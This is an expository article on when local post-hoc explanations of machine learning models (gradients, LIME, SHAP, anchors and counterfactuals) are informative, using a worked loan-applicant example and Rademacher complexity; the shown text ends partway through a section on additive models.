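# Why explanations of a model are informative only when the class of possible models is restricted

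## What does a local explanation report, and what does its receiver already know?

Researchers in explainable machine learning try to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. Some build models simple enough to read directly. Others leave the model as it is and compute a statement about it afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. The explanation is local if it concerns the model's output for one particular input, such as why one applicant did not get a loan rather than how the bank lends in general.

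Companies like post-hoc methods because they work on a finished model without reducing its accuracy. These methods also matter legally, because Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of certain decisions that rest on high-risk AI systems. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), the right covers the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act's separate transparency duties for companies that supply stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027.

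### One applicant, four explanations

A trained model is treated here as a function f, called the decision function. It takes a list x of d numbers, one for each recorded feature of a person, and returns a single number f(x), the score. The bank lends if the score reaches a threshold and refuses otherwise. How training produced f does not matter here.

Günther and colleagues use the example of a 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her current account, whose application an automated system turns down. They leave the bank's function open. To have something to calculate with, suppose it is

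f(x) = 0.01 × income + 0.02 × balance − 0.78,

with both amounts in thousands of dollars, no role for age, and a threshold of 0. The applicant, whose input we can call x0, scores 0.50 + 0.08 − 0.78 = −0.20, and the bank refuses. Nobody needs help in understanding a formula this short, but it lets a reader check each kind of explanation by hand.

The gradient ∇f(x0) lists how fast the score changes at x0 when each feature rises slightly and the others stay fixed. For the applicant it is 0.01 for income, 0.02 for balance and 0 for age. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed using the gradient as an explanation in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009). The sign of each entry shows whether the prediction rises or falls as the feature increases, and the size shows how strongly. They also noticed that the raw score of a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier,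 can fall back towards zero far from the training data, which makes the gradient there point to the wrong class. To fix this, they fitted a smooth probability estimate that mimics the classifier and took the gradient of that estimate.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, a method that gets something similar without derivatives. LIME perturbs the input many times, records the model's output for each perturbed copy, and fits a linear model with few terms to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original.

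**SHAP.** This method comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who borrowed it from the game theory of dividing a joint gain among players. It starts from a value function v(S), defined for every subset S of the features. Fix the features in S at the applicant's values, draw the remaining ones at random from the population, and take the average score. (The usual software draws the remaining features without regard to the fixed ones. A less common variant draws them conditionally on the fixed ones.) The SHAP score of feature j is then

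Φ_j = Σ |S|!(d−|S|−1)!/d! × (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j. The weight looks forbidding but has a plain meaning. Imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time, in random order. The weight is the chance that exactly the features in S come out before j, so Φ_j is the average jump in the expected score at the moment when j comes out. With three features there are four possible sets S for each j, and their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

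Suppose the average applicant earns $55,000 and has a balance of $12,000, which makes the mean score 0.01. Revealing our applicant's balance of $4,000 lowers the expected score by 0.02 × 8 = 0.16. The drop is the same whichever features were revealed earlier, because this function adds a separate term for each feature. If it were not additive, the drop would depend on the order, and the formula would average over the orders. SHAP assigns −0.16 to balance, −0.05 to income and 0 to age. The gradient made balance twice as important as income, but SHAP makes it about three times as important because SHAP also accounts for how far the applicant is from the average.

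The three scores add up to −0.21, which is the applicant's score minus the mean score. This is no accident. SHAP scores always satisfy

Φ_1 + … + Φ_d = f(x0) − E[f(X)],

where E[f(X)] is the mean prediction over the population. Game theorists call the property efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. A person who has the prediction and all the SHAP scores can thus work out the model's mean prediction, which is a fact about the whole population.

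**Anchor.** An anchor is a rule that the applicant satisfies, and most people who satisfy it get the same decision as the applicant. On tabular data, the rule describes a box, possibly unbounded on some sides. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) trained 400 boosted trees on data from the website Lending Club. One of the rules they obtained was that the model predicts a bad loan if the FICO credit score is at most 649. An anchor's coverage is the probability that a random person satisfies the rule, and its precision is the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same decision as x0.

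One rule for our applicant is "income at most $60,000 and balance at most $6,000". The highest score inside that box is 0.60 + 0.12 − 0.78 = −0.06, so the bank refuses everyone in it, and the rule is a perfect anchor with precision 1. If we drop the condition on income, the coverage grows, but somebody with a balance of $4,000 and an income of $100,000 now satisfies the rule and gets the loan, so the precision falls below 1. Ribeiro and colleagues set the required precision at 0.95 in their experiments and, among the rules that reach it, prefer the one with the largest coverage. They estimate precision by sampling, so a rule meets the requirement only with high probability.

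A **counterfactual** explanation gives a different input that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. The bank advises the 32-year-old to raise her balance to $14,000. Under our formula, that brings her score to exactly 0, so the bank lends.

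Whether a balance of $14,000 is the smallest change that works depends on how we measure distance. It is the smallest if we add up the changes in dollars, because a dollar of balance counts for twice as much as a dollar of income. In straight-line distance, an income of $54,000 with a balance of $12,000 is closer. For any distance measure, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call the nearest input with a different decision a strong counterfactual, and any input with a different decision a weak one. Only a strong counterfactual guarantees that every input closer to x0 gets the same decision as x0.

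Practical algorithms produce the weak kind. Wachter and colleagues search for an input x′ that makes λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x0, x′) small, where y′ is the desired score and d is the distance, and they raise λ until the score is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck in a local minimum, a point that is better than its immediate surroundings but worse than some point further away. They therefore start it from several random points and keep the best result, but this does not prove that no closer input exists.

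### Where each method looks

A gradient depends on f only in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of x0. SHAP depends on f at the inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant, and on its mean over everybody. An anchor depends on the decisions inside its box. A weak counterfactual gives the decision at one other point.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including the gradient, LIME and a standard way of computing SHAP, all fit a linear model to f. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood where they fit it and in how they measure the error. The paper also proves that however well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as that of the best linear model over the whole input space. This lower bound is zero if f is linear, but it can be large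 if f is strongly curved, in which case no linear explanation fits well in every neighbourhood.

Wachter and colleagues give an example of the same limitation. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from entrance scores, earlier grades and race, and asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. When they restricted race to its two recorded values, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race. Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding from a white student's counterfactual that the network ignored race, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

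### What the receiver knows beforehand

The applicant sees the decision, the explanation and perhaps the score, but not the formula. She may still know something about what sort of function the bank uses. Günther and colleagues represent this knowledge by a function class F, the set of all functions she considers possible before she receives the explanation. F might contain every function that a random forest (a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees) can produce, every decision tree of depth three, or every function with Lipschitz constant 1.

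F describes what the receiver knows, not the model itself. The bank's formula above is linear, and therefore also differentiable and continuous. Someone who knows only that it is continuous has a much larger F than someone who knows that it is linear, even though the formula is the same.

Three ways of limiting F matter most in what follows.

- **Tree depth K.** A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about single features and assigns a fixed score at the end of each path, called a leaf. The depth K is the largest number of questions on any path, so the tree has at most 2^K leaves. A tree that asks first about balance and then about income has depth 2 and at most four leaves; depth 20 allows more than a million.
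- **Lipschitz constant L.** This bounds how fast the function's value can change: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. If L is 0.04 per thousand dollars, nobody within $5,000 of an applicant who scores −0.20 can reach a score of 0. A tree whose score jumps at a split has no finite L.
- **Curvature bound β.** This bounds how fast the gradient can change: ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖. A linear function has β = 0, and x² has β = 2.

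L and β are easy to confuse. The function sin(100x)/100 never has a slope steeper than 1, so L = 1. But its slope changes from 1 to −1 as x moves by about 0.03, so β is much larger, at 100.

### The promise and the conjecture

These methods were meant for more than short formulas. Baehrens and colleagues already offered their procedure for any classification method, subject to a set of assumptions. Ribeiro and colleagues subtitled their 2016 paper "Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" and applied LIME to random forests and to Google's Inception image network, treating each as a black box. For Lundberg and Lee, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, while ensembles and deep networks need a separate, simpler model to explain them. Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals partly because a network with over ten million parameters has no inner logic that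 one could convey to a layperson.

Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggested telling the user how good the fit was. Two years later, they used LIME to explain a sentiment model's predictions for two sentences. In one explanation the word "not" counted as positive, presumably because the sentence said that a film was "not bad". A user who assumed that "not" also counted as positive in the other sentence would have been wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues blamed unclear coverage, meaning that a linear explanation does not specify the region in which it holds. They proposed anchors to address this, and in a user study people predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately with anchors than with linear explanations.

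In 2025 Günther and colleagues suggested that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of method. They conjectured informally that a decision function f must already be simple if it admits useful local post-hoc explanations at every input. An explanation is useful in their sense if the receiver learns something substantial about f that she did not know from the prediction alone. They make this precise with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels.

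One can object that a local explanation is supposed to account for one decision, so perhaps nobody should expect it to reveal how the model treats other people. Günther and colleagues reply that practical methods all probe f at inputs other than x0, so the explanation necessarily restricts how f can behave there. They also doubt that one can formally judge the quality of explanations while treating each in isolation.

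A more practical reply is that the loan applicant wants to act on what the bank told her. In Günther and colleagues' version, she plans to save $5,000 a year for two years and then apply again. She assumes that a balance somewhat above $14,000 would also be enough and that being 34 by then won't matter. Both assumptions are correct under the formula supposed here. But a bank whose function approves a balance of $14,000 and refuses one of $15,000 would have given her the same refusal and advice. If she knows only that f belongs to F, how much can she learn from the prediction and explanation together about any input other than her own?

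## How can one test whether an explanation says anything about the model?

Suppose a bank sorts loan applicants by income into ten bins, numbered 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest), and decides by bin alone. It refuses an applicant in bin 4 and gives her the counterfactual that she would have got the loan in bin 7. How much the counterfactual tells her depends on which rules she thought the bank might be using.

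If the bank could treat each bin however it liked, there would be 2^10 = 1,024 possible rules. Half of them, 512, refuse bin 4, and 256 of those also approve bin 7, so the counterfactual rules out 256 of those 512. But the remaining 256 rules are evenly split on every other bin. For example, 128 approve bin 8 and 128 refuse it, the same even split as before she heard anything from the bank. So she can't tell whether an income slightly higher than the bank suggested would also get her the loan.

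Now suppose she knows that the bank approves everybody from some bin t upward. That leaves only 11 rules, one for each t from 1 to 10 and one that approves nobody. Seven of them refuse bin 4, and three of those seven approve bin 7 (t = 5, 6 or 7). The counterfactual rules out only four rules, but the three that remain all approve bins 8, 9 and 10 and differ only on bins 5 and 6.

Counting the excluded rules therefore gives the wrong answer, since she learned almost nothing when the counterfactual excluded 256 rules and a great deal when it excluded four. The share of rules excluded is no better a measure, because it was nearly the same in both cases, at half in the first and four sevenths in the second. A useful measure has to reflect how differently the remaining rules can still treat other people.

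### Before and after the explanation

Günther and colleagues build their test from two sets of functions. Once the receiver has the prediction, she can discard every function in F that disagrees with it, which leaves

F_predict = all g in F with g(x0) = f(x0).

Then she gets the explanation and also discards every function that does not fit it, which leaves F_explain. For gradients and SHAP scores, which are unique, a function fits if it would have produced the same explanation at x0. Anchors and counterfactuals are not unique, so a function fits if the given explanation would have been valid for it. In the unrestricted bin example, F_predict has 512 members and F_explain has 256.

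A valid counterfactual need not be the nearest one, so a rule that approves both bin 5 and bin 7 stays in F_explain even though bin 5 is closer. If the bank had guaranteed that bin 7 was the nearest approved bin, making it a strong counterfactual, the applicant could also conclude that the bank refuses bins 2, 3, 5 and 6, which would leave only 16 of the 1,024 rules.

An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is strictly smaller than F_predict, so that the receiver can rule out at least one function. This condition is very weak, and one can meet it just by adding absurd functions to F that the explanation then excludes. Günther and colleagues therefore add a stronger condition, calling an explanation informative if F_explain also has a strictly smaller Rademacher complexity than F_predict.

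### Fitting coin flips

Rademacher complexity comes from learning theory, where it helps to bound how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. The idea is to give a class of functions a task with no pattern in it and see how well its best member copes. Draw n inputs x_1, …, x_n at random from the population, and toss a fair coin for each to get a label σ_i of +1 or −1. Then pick the function in the class that matches these labels best. The complexity is its average score over many such draws:

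R_n(F) = E_x E_σ [ sup over g in F of (1/n) Σ σ_i g(x_i) ].

The two E's are averages over the random inputs and the random labels. "Sup" is the largest value that functions in the class reach or come arbitrarily close to. A term σ_i g(x_i) is positive if g(x_i) has the same sign as the coin flip σ_i and negative otherwise.

If the class contains a single function, the complexity is 0, because the function's agreements and disagreements with the random labels cancel on average. If the functions take values between −1 and 1, the complexity is at most 1. It equals 1 for every n when the class is interpolating, meaning that for any labels on any finite sample, some function in the class fits them.

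A class of straight lines lies in between, and one can work it out by hand for n = 1. Let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The receiver knows that f is a line with a slope between −1 and 1, and she learns that f(0.5) = 0. So F_predict consists of the lines w(x − 0.5) with |w| at most 1. For a randomly drawn input x and label σ, the best line has slope 1 or −1, whichever makes its sign at x match σ, and it scores |x − 0.5|. The average of |x − 0.5| is a quarter, so R_1(F_predict) = 0.25.

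Now she also receives the gradient at 0.5, which is w. If w is 0.3, only one line is left, and its score is 0.3 × σ × (x − 0.5), which averages to 0 because σ is as often positive as negative. The complexity has fallen from 0.25 to 0, so the gradient was informative. With n = 2, the complexity before she receives the gradient is lower, at 1/6, because one slope has to fit two random labels.

Without a limit on the slope w, a steep enough line could score arbitrarily high, and the complexity would be infinite before and after most explanations. Günther and colleagues avoid this by mostly assuming bounded functions. They chose Rademacher complexity because it accounts for the distribution of the data and because one can compute or bound it for many classes. Other measures of information are possible and may not always agree with this one.

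### One bin or one point

For the bank's income rules, we write +1 for approval and −1 for refusal, and assume that each bin holds the same number of people. With n = 1, the complexity R_1 is then the share of people whose decision the remaining rules disagree about. If the rules disagree about the sampled bin, one of them always matches the coin flip, so the score is 1. If they all agree, they match it half of the time, so the average score is 0.

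| Rules considered possible | R_1 after the refusal | R_1 after the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, 10 bins | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Thresholds only, 10 bins | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Any rule, 1,000 bins | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Thresholds only, 1,000 bins | 0.6 | 0.299 |

In the top row, the complexity falls from 0.9 to 0.8, so by the definition the counterfactual is informative even for somebody who thinks any rule is possible. This is correct, but she learns only the decision for people in bin 7, who make up a tenth of the population.

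The lower rows divide the same incomes into a hundred times as many bins, with a refusal in bin 400 and an approval in bin 700. The counterfactual then settles the decision for only one person in a thousand under the unrestricted class, but still for about three in ten under the threshold rules. If income is continuous, a randomly drawn person has zero chance of having exactly the income named in the counterfactual, so the counterfactual provides no gain for the unrestricted class. In their follow-up on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues use this fact to prove that a bare counterfactual is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function with values between 0 and 1.

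Banks record money to the cent and age in whole years, so the chance of an exact match on every feature is tiny, but the strict theorem assumes it is zero. For a bank that records more than a handful of features, this assumption seems harmless for practical conclusions, since hardly any other applicant will share all of the counterfactual's values.

The sample size n matters too, because some facts do not settle any single applicant's decision. Suppose the bank had instead told the applicant in bin 4 that it approves exactly five of the ten bins. Each of the other nine bins could still go either way, so R_1 stays at 0.9. But bin 4 is one of the five refused bins, so only four of the others can be refused. If a sample contains five other bins and all five coins come up "refuse", no remaining rule can match them, although some rule in F_predict can. The statement is therefore informative if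 and only if n is at least 5. SHAP scores contain this kind of information, namely the model's mean output.

The definition fixes one value of n, but an explanation may be informative only when n is at or above some threshold. Günther and colleagues consider the exact choice of n unimportant in many cases, provided that n is large enough to exclude degenerate situations.

### How to settle a case

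F_explain is always a subset of F_predict, so it can never fit labels better. An explanation therefore either lowers the complexity or leaves it unchanged, and one can find out which without calculating the complexity of either class.

To prove that an explanation is informative, it is enough to find a set of draws with probability above zero on which F_explain does worse on average than F_predict. F_explain cannot do better on the other draws, so its overall average must be lower. For the threshold rules, one such draw is a person in bin 9 with the label "refuse". The rule that approves nobody matches this label, but the counterfactual excludes that rule, and none of the remaining rules match.

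One can prove that an explanation is not informative by showing that, for every function g in F_predict and almost every random sample, some function in F_explain has the same values as g on that sample. The receiver can then fit labels as well with F_explain as with F_predict, so the two complexities are equal. The function in F_explain may depend on the sample and may differ from g at any point outside it.

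### Explanations that should fail

A sensible test should reject explanations that are obviously worthless, and Günther and colleagues check several.

An explanation that does not depend on f is trivial. For example, a bank might always name the applicant's largest recorded number as the reason, use a statistical analysis to report the direction in which people similar to her vary most, or make up something plausible without looking at the model. Every function in F_predict would have come with the same explanation, so the explanation rules none of them out, and F_explain equals F_predict. This holds even if the explanation is true. The applicant may learn something about people from an estimate of which features cause which others among similar applicants, but she learns nothing about the bank's function.

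The "explanation" f(x0) fails for a different reason. If the applicant asks why she scored −0.20 and the bank answers that her score was −0.20, the answer is accurate and depends on both the model and her data. But she had already used that number to narrow F to F_predict, so the answer rules out no further models.

Gradients of decision trees show why the definition needs its second condition. A tree's gradient is zero everywhere except at the splits, where it does not exist. Suppose the applicant knows that the bank uses a tree of depth 3, and she receives a gradient of zero for every feature. This explanation is non-trivial because it rules out some trees, namely those with a split running exactly through her own values.

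The explanation is still not informative, because for any sample of people, the proof replaces each excluded tree with a remaining one that gives the same scores. Suppose an excluded tree asks whether the balance is at most $4,000, which is exactly what she has in her account, and the next higher balance in the sample is $4,300. Moving the split to $4,100 sends her and everyone in the sample down the same branches as before. The new tree has the same depth and gives them all the same scores, but it no longer splits at her balance. One can repeat this for every split at her values. The remaining trees can therefore fit any labels that the excluded trees could fit.

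This agrees with common sense, because the zeros are correct but every depth-3 tree the bank might plausibly use would have produced them.

Whether an explanation is informative can also depend on what the receiver already knows. Günther and colleagues show this with polynomials. Gradients are informative if the receiver knows bounds on the polynomial's degree and coefficients, and uninformative if the degree could be anything. But a receiver who already knows that f is linear with a slope of 1 in every feature also learns nothing from the gradient, because she could have written it down herself. She needs to know enough to generalise from the explanation, but not so much that it is redundant.

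### Faithful but empty

Researchers more often judge explanations by their faithfulness, also called fidelity. Its many versions all aim to ensure that the explanation reflects the model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) places it in a chain of checks, where reliability compares the model's predictions with what happens in the world and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. The paper argues that neither check establishes that the model works the same way as the phenomenon it predicts.

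An explanation is informative only if it tells the receiver something they didn't already know. Repeating the score f(x0) is perfectly faithful, and so is reporting a tree's zero gradients, but both fail this test. A faithfulness score alone would not show this because it doesn't depend on what the receiver already knew.

The informativeness test can miss an error that a faithfulness check would catch. Suppose a bug in the bank's software reverses every sign in the gradient. The applicant reads that a higher balance would lower her score, which is false. But the functions that share her reversed gradient under the buggy software are exactly those that would have shared her true gradient under the correct software, so F_explain is unchanged and the explanation counts as just as informative. The test implicitly assumes that the receiver knows precisely how the software computes its output,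 and someone who knew about the bug could undo it. Günther and colleagues regard their notion as covering many formulations of faithfulness and going beyond them, since an explanation with no connection to f cannot be informative, but in this respect they claim too much.

Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not specify what the information consists of or how a person could extract it. They consider this an advantage for their negative results, which hold whatever kind of information someone hoped to find, and they describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. But it limits their positive results, because an explanation counts as informative if an ideal reasoner could use it to narrow down the model's behaviour, which an actual loan applicant may be far from able to do.

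### Classes, not single functions

The test measures the complexity of a class of functions, not of the bank's actual function. One could try to measure the complexity of a single function directly, for instance by how much it varies or how short a description of it could be. Günther and colleagues instead followed standard learning theory, where classes of functions have proved much easier to reason about than individual ones. Rademacher complexity could not measure how complicated the bank's function is anyway, because it is 0 for any single function, whether that function is a three-term formula or a tree with a million leaves.

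The test applies to the class of possible models, so an explanation can be uninformative even when the model itself is simple. The applicant can learn everything about the bank's linear formula from its gradient if she knows that the formula is linear, but the gradient is uninformative if she knows only that the formula is differentiable. She needs grounds to believe that the model is simple, so in practice the bank usually has to disclose that it is.

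The paper's original title obscured this. Günther and colleagues released it in August 2025 as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, which sounds like a claim about individual functions. Its public record now has the title *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which fits the theorems better. The 2025 abstract defined an informative explanation as one that reduces the complexity of the space of plausible decision functions, while the current abstract refers to restricting prediction behaviour. The new wording is close to what R_1 measures in the income example, the share of people whose decision is still open.

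The definitions and proofs above come from the 2025 text. The October 2026 version of the follow-up on explanation cards still compares the Rademacher complexities of F_explain and F_predict. But Günther and colleagues cite the earlier paper there under its old title, so this is only weak evidence that the revised paper keeps the same definition.

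## Why does an explanation say nothing when the model could be almost any function?

An explanation lowers the complexity of a class only if F_explain, the set of functions consistent with the explanation, fits random labels less well than the full class does. Günther and colleagues prove that an explanation is not informative if all functions take values between −1 and 1 and F_explain is interpolating, meaning that it can fit any labels on a random sample of any size.

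To see why, take any labels σ_1, …, σ_n that the coins produce. F_explain contains a function g with g(x_i) = σ_i for every i, and its score is

(1/n) Σ σ_i g(x_i) = (1/n) Σ σ_i² = 1.

No function with values between −1 and 1 can score more than 1, so R_n(F_explain) = 1. F_predict contains F_explain, so its complexity is at least 1. It cannot exceed 1 either, so the two classes have equal complexity.

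With the lemma, most of the negative results can be proved by construction. Given an explanation, a sample and an arbitrary list of labels, one has to build a function in F that fits the labels and for which the explanation is still valid.

### One more point to fit

A weak counterfactual is the easiest case. The refused applicant learns that a balance of $14,000 would have got her the loan. The function has to give her a score of −0.20, approve the counterfactual input and match any labels we assign to n sampled people, so its output is constrained at n + 2 points. If the features have a continuous distribution, these points all differ with probability 1. A tree of unlimited depth can put a small box around each point and give each box its own value. A continuous function can do the same with a narrow bump over each point, and a differentiable function with a rounded bump. F_explain is therefore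 interpolating for all three classes, and the counterfactual is uninformative.

### Swapping the function near the applicant

A gradient concerns the slope at x0 rather than the value somewhere else, so it calls for a different construction. Let F be all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1, and let g be any function in F_predict. It agrees with f at x0 but may have a completely different gradient there. With probability 1, nobody in the sample coincides with x0, so one can choose a distance ε so small that no sampled person lies within ε of her. Günther and colleagues then build a function g̃ that equals f within ε/2 of x0, equals g beyond ε, and passes smoothly from one to the other in between. One way to do it is

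g̃(x) = w(x) f(x) + (1 − w(x)) g(x),

where w is a smooth function that is 1 in the inner ball and 0 outside the outer one. Because g̃ is always a weighted average of f and g, it stays between −1 and 1. It has the value and gradient of f at x0, so it belongs to F_explain, and it has the values of g on the whole sample. Whatever labels g could fit, g̃ fits equally well. The receiver has learned the slope in a ball of unknown size, and for all she knows the ball may be too small to contain anyone else.

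A receiver can dismiss functions like g̃, which look contrived and which no bank would build on purpose, only by relying on something she knows about the bank's model. Her F is then smaller than the class of all differentiable functions.

Processing the gradient further does not make the explanation informative. If the bank reports only the largest entry, or only the sign of each entry, every function that fits the full gradient also fits the report. The new F_explain therefore lies between the old one and F_predict. Those two have the same complexity, so the new one does too.

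Günther and colleagues expect similar results for methods that average gradients over a small neighbourhood. They are less sure about integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to x0, because the path crosses a larger part of the input space. But the same replacement works for differentiable functions of two or more features. The path is a line segment, and with probability 1 no sampled person lies on it. We can therefore use f inside a thin tube around the path and g outside it without changing the integrated gradients.

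**Polynomials.** These cannot be swapped in a small ball, since a polynomial that equals f in any ball, however small, equals f everywhere. Polynomials of unlimited degree nevertheless behave like the differentiable functions. With one feature, the trick is to add the term

c (x − x0)(x − x_1) … (x − x_n)

to g. The term is zero at x0 and at every sampled person, so it changes none of their scores. Its slope at x0 is c(x0 − x_1) … (x0 − x_n), and a suitable c gives this any value one likes. Elsewhere the term may push the score outside the permitted range. To prevent this, one can multiply it by a high power of 1 − (x − x0)²/R², with R larger than the range of the data. This factor is 1 at x0 and smaller everywhere else, so a high enough power flattens the term without changing its slope at x0. If a slight overshoot remains, shrinking g a little towards f(x0) removes it. The sampled scores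 then move a little as well, but the complexity is a supremum, so it is enough to come arbitrarily close.

**Nearly straight lines.** The gradient can also fail when the receiver already knows a lot. Suppose again that a feature x is uniform between 0 and 1, and that the receiver knows f is a line with a slope between −1 and 1 and f(0.5) = 0. Receiving the gradient reduced the complexity from 0.25 to 0. Now suppose she knows only that f is differentiable and stays within ε = 0.01 of such a line.

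The wiggle 0.005 × sin(2000(x − 0.5)) is too small to notice on most plots, but its slope at 0.5 is 10. If f is a line of slope 0.3 plus this wiggle, its gradient at 0.5 is 10.3. A line of slope −1 plus a gentler wiggle can have a gradient of 0.3 at the same point. So we can no longer infer the slope of the line from the gradient.

For n = 1, we can compute the complexity by hand. The underlying line need not pass through 0 at x = 0.5, since f may differ from it by up to 0.01 there. At a sampled x, the line can then reach almost |x − 0.5| + 0.01, and f can lie almost 0.01 above the line. The best score is therefore |x − 0.5| + 0.02, which averages 0.27. The complexity is still 0.27 once the gradient is known, because we can change f in a tiny ball around 0.5 to match that gradient while keeping it within 0.01 of the line.

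This class is not interpolating, and 0.27 is far below the maximum of 1. The receiver can predict a lot about f, but the gradient doesn't help her do so, because the functions can change direction quickly near x0, however simple they look on a larger scale. A second prediction would help her much more, because the value of f(1) would determine the slope of the line to within 0.04.

### Exceptions inside the box

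Günther and colleagues show that for trees of unlimited depth, an anchor does not lower the complexity if its precision p lies strictly between 0 and 1, even though the anchor covers a whole region. A precision below 1 permits exceptions, and in a deep tree these can fall wherever the sampled people are.

Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that her anchor covers 10% of the population and has precision 0.95. The model then approves 5% of the people in the anchor, or 0.5% of the population. Draw 1,000 people, of whom about 100 fall into the anchor, and suppose that the coins assign "approve" to all 100. The tree approves a tiny box of probability 0.00001 around each of them, for a total of 0.001. It also approves another region inside the anchor with probability 0.004, which brings the total to 0.005. It refuses everybody else in the anchor, including the applicant. The anchor still has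 precision 0.95, although the tree approves every sampled person in it. Outside the anchor, the tree can fit the remaining 900 labels freely. Only an anchor with precision 1 would have ruled out the approvals inside it.

A 95% rule does tell the applicant something new. Under every function in F_explain, a new person drawn at random from the anchor has a 95% chance of a refusal. Rademacher complexity does not capture this, because it lets us pick the function after seeing the sample, and some function always has its exceptions exactly where the sampled people are. The theorem shows that the anchor rules out no pattern of decisions on a finite list of people. This does not make the rule a poor predictor for one new person, and I would not read "uninformative" that way.

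### SHAP scores and the averages behind them

SHAP averages f over much of the input space, so changing f near x0 is not enough to defeat it. But its scores depend only on the mean prediction and on the values of f in D, the set of inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. D contains everyone aged 32, everyone who earns exactly $50,000 and everyone with exactly $4,000 in the account.

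*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) makes a similar observation about a version of SHAP in which a masking map turns each set of known features into an input. The scores then depend only on the values of f at the inputs this map produces. With three features there are at most eight such inputs, so a flexible function has to fit at most eight more points, much as with a counterfactual.

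In the usual version, d features give d scores, which depend on 2^d − 1 unknown averages. Ten features therefore give ten equations in 1,023 unknowns. With two features, the scores determine the mean prediction, through the efficiency property, and the difference between the averages v({1}) and v({2}), but not either of those two values.

If the features are continuous, D has probability zero. With two features, D consists of two lines that cross at x0, and with probability 1 no sampled person lies on either line. Günther and colleagues use this fact for trees of unlimited depth.

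1. Start from any function g in F_explain, and draw a sample with arbitrary labels σ_i.
2. Put a box B_i around each sampled person, small enough to avoid D, and change the score in the box to σ_i. If the box has probability p_i, this shifts the mean by p_i times the difference between σ_i and the average of g in the box.
3. Choose a rectangle C that avoids D and all the boxes. Give it a constant score equal to the average of g on C, minus the total shift divided by the probability of C.
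4. Leave g as it is everywhere else.

The new function has the same mean and the same values in D as the old one, so all its SHAP scores are unchanged. It also fits every label. If the boxes are small enough, the correction on C is small too, and the score there stays between −1 and 1. F_explain is therefore interpolating.

A two-feature example shows how little the correction requires. We measure income and balance by rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and assume that they are independent. The applicant is at (0.5, 0.5). The bank's tree outputs −0.4 for everyone with an income rank between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0 for everyone else, so its mean output is 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08. The applicant's SHAP score is −0.32 for income and 0 for balance, which the tree never uses.

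Suppose we sample four people, at (0.2, 0.7), (0.3, 0.9), (0.7, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.8), and all four coins come up +1. We draw a box of probability 0.001 around each person and raise the score inside from 0 to +1, which raises the mean by 4 × 0.001 = 0.004. The rectangle of people with an income rank below 0.4 and a balance rank below 0.5 has probability 0.2, so lowering its score from 0 to −0.02 brings the mean back to −0.08. Neither the boxes nor the rectangle touches the two lines through the applicant, and the SHAP scores are still −0.32 and 0. For a sample of 4,000 people, we could use boxes of probability 0.000001 and the same correction.

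If the bank lends at a score of 0 or more, the correction switches a fifth of all applicants from approved to refused without changing any of our applicant's SHAP scores.

The tree can change much more than this. A new tree could keep the old scores in two very thin strips around the lines through the applicant and, everywhere else, give about 0.84 to people with a balance above the median and −1 to people below it. These scores average −0.08, so the mean is right, and the SHAP score for balance is still 0. Yet balance now decides every application except those from the few people whose income or balance nearly equals hers. A receiver who knows only that the bank uses some decision tree cannot tell this bank from one that ignores balance.

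Günther and colleagues state the theorem for every tree f, but it needs a small exception. If the bank gives everybody the highest possible score, 1, the SHAP scores reveal that the mean is 1. A function that never exceeds 1 and has a mean of 1 must equal 1 almost everywhere, so the explanation determines the function almost everywhere. The correction step fails because no region can score above 1 to make up for a lower score elsewhere. The exception hardly matters in practice, because a bank that gives everyone the top score has little need of a model.

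The result applies to the numbers people actually compute for tree models. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) notes that TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for trees and forests, uses the value function assumed here.

### Additive models

One might blame the way features interact in a deep tree. A generalised additive model has no interactions, because its score is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature:

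g(x) = g_1(x^(1)) + … + g_d(x^(d)).

For such a model, the SHAP score of feature j is g_j at the applicant's value minus the average of g_j over the population. In the bank's formula, the income term is 0.50 for the applicant and 0.55 on average, which gives the score of −0.05. Researchers often regard these models as the best case for SHAP because each score depends on only one term.

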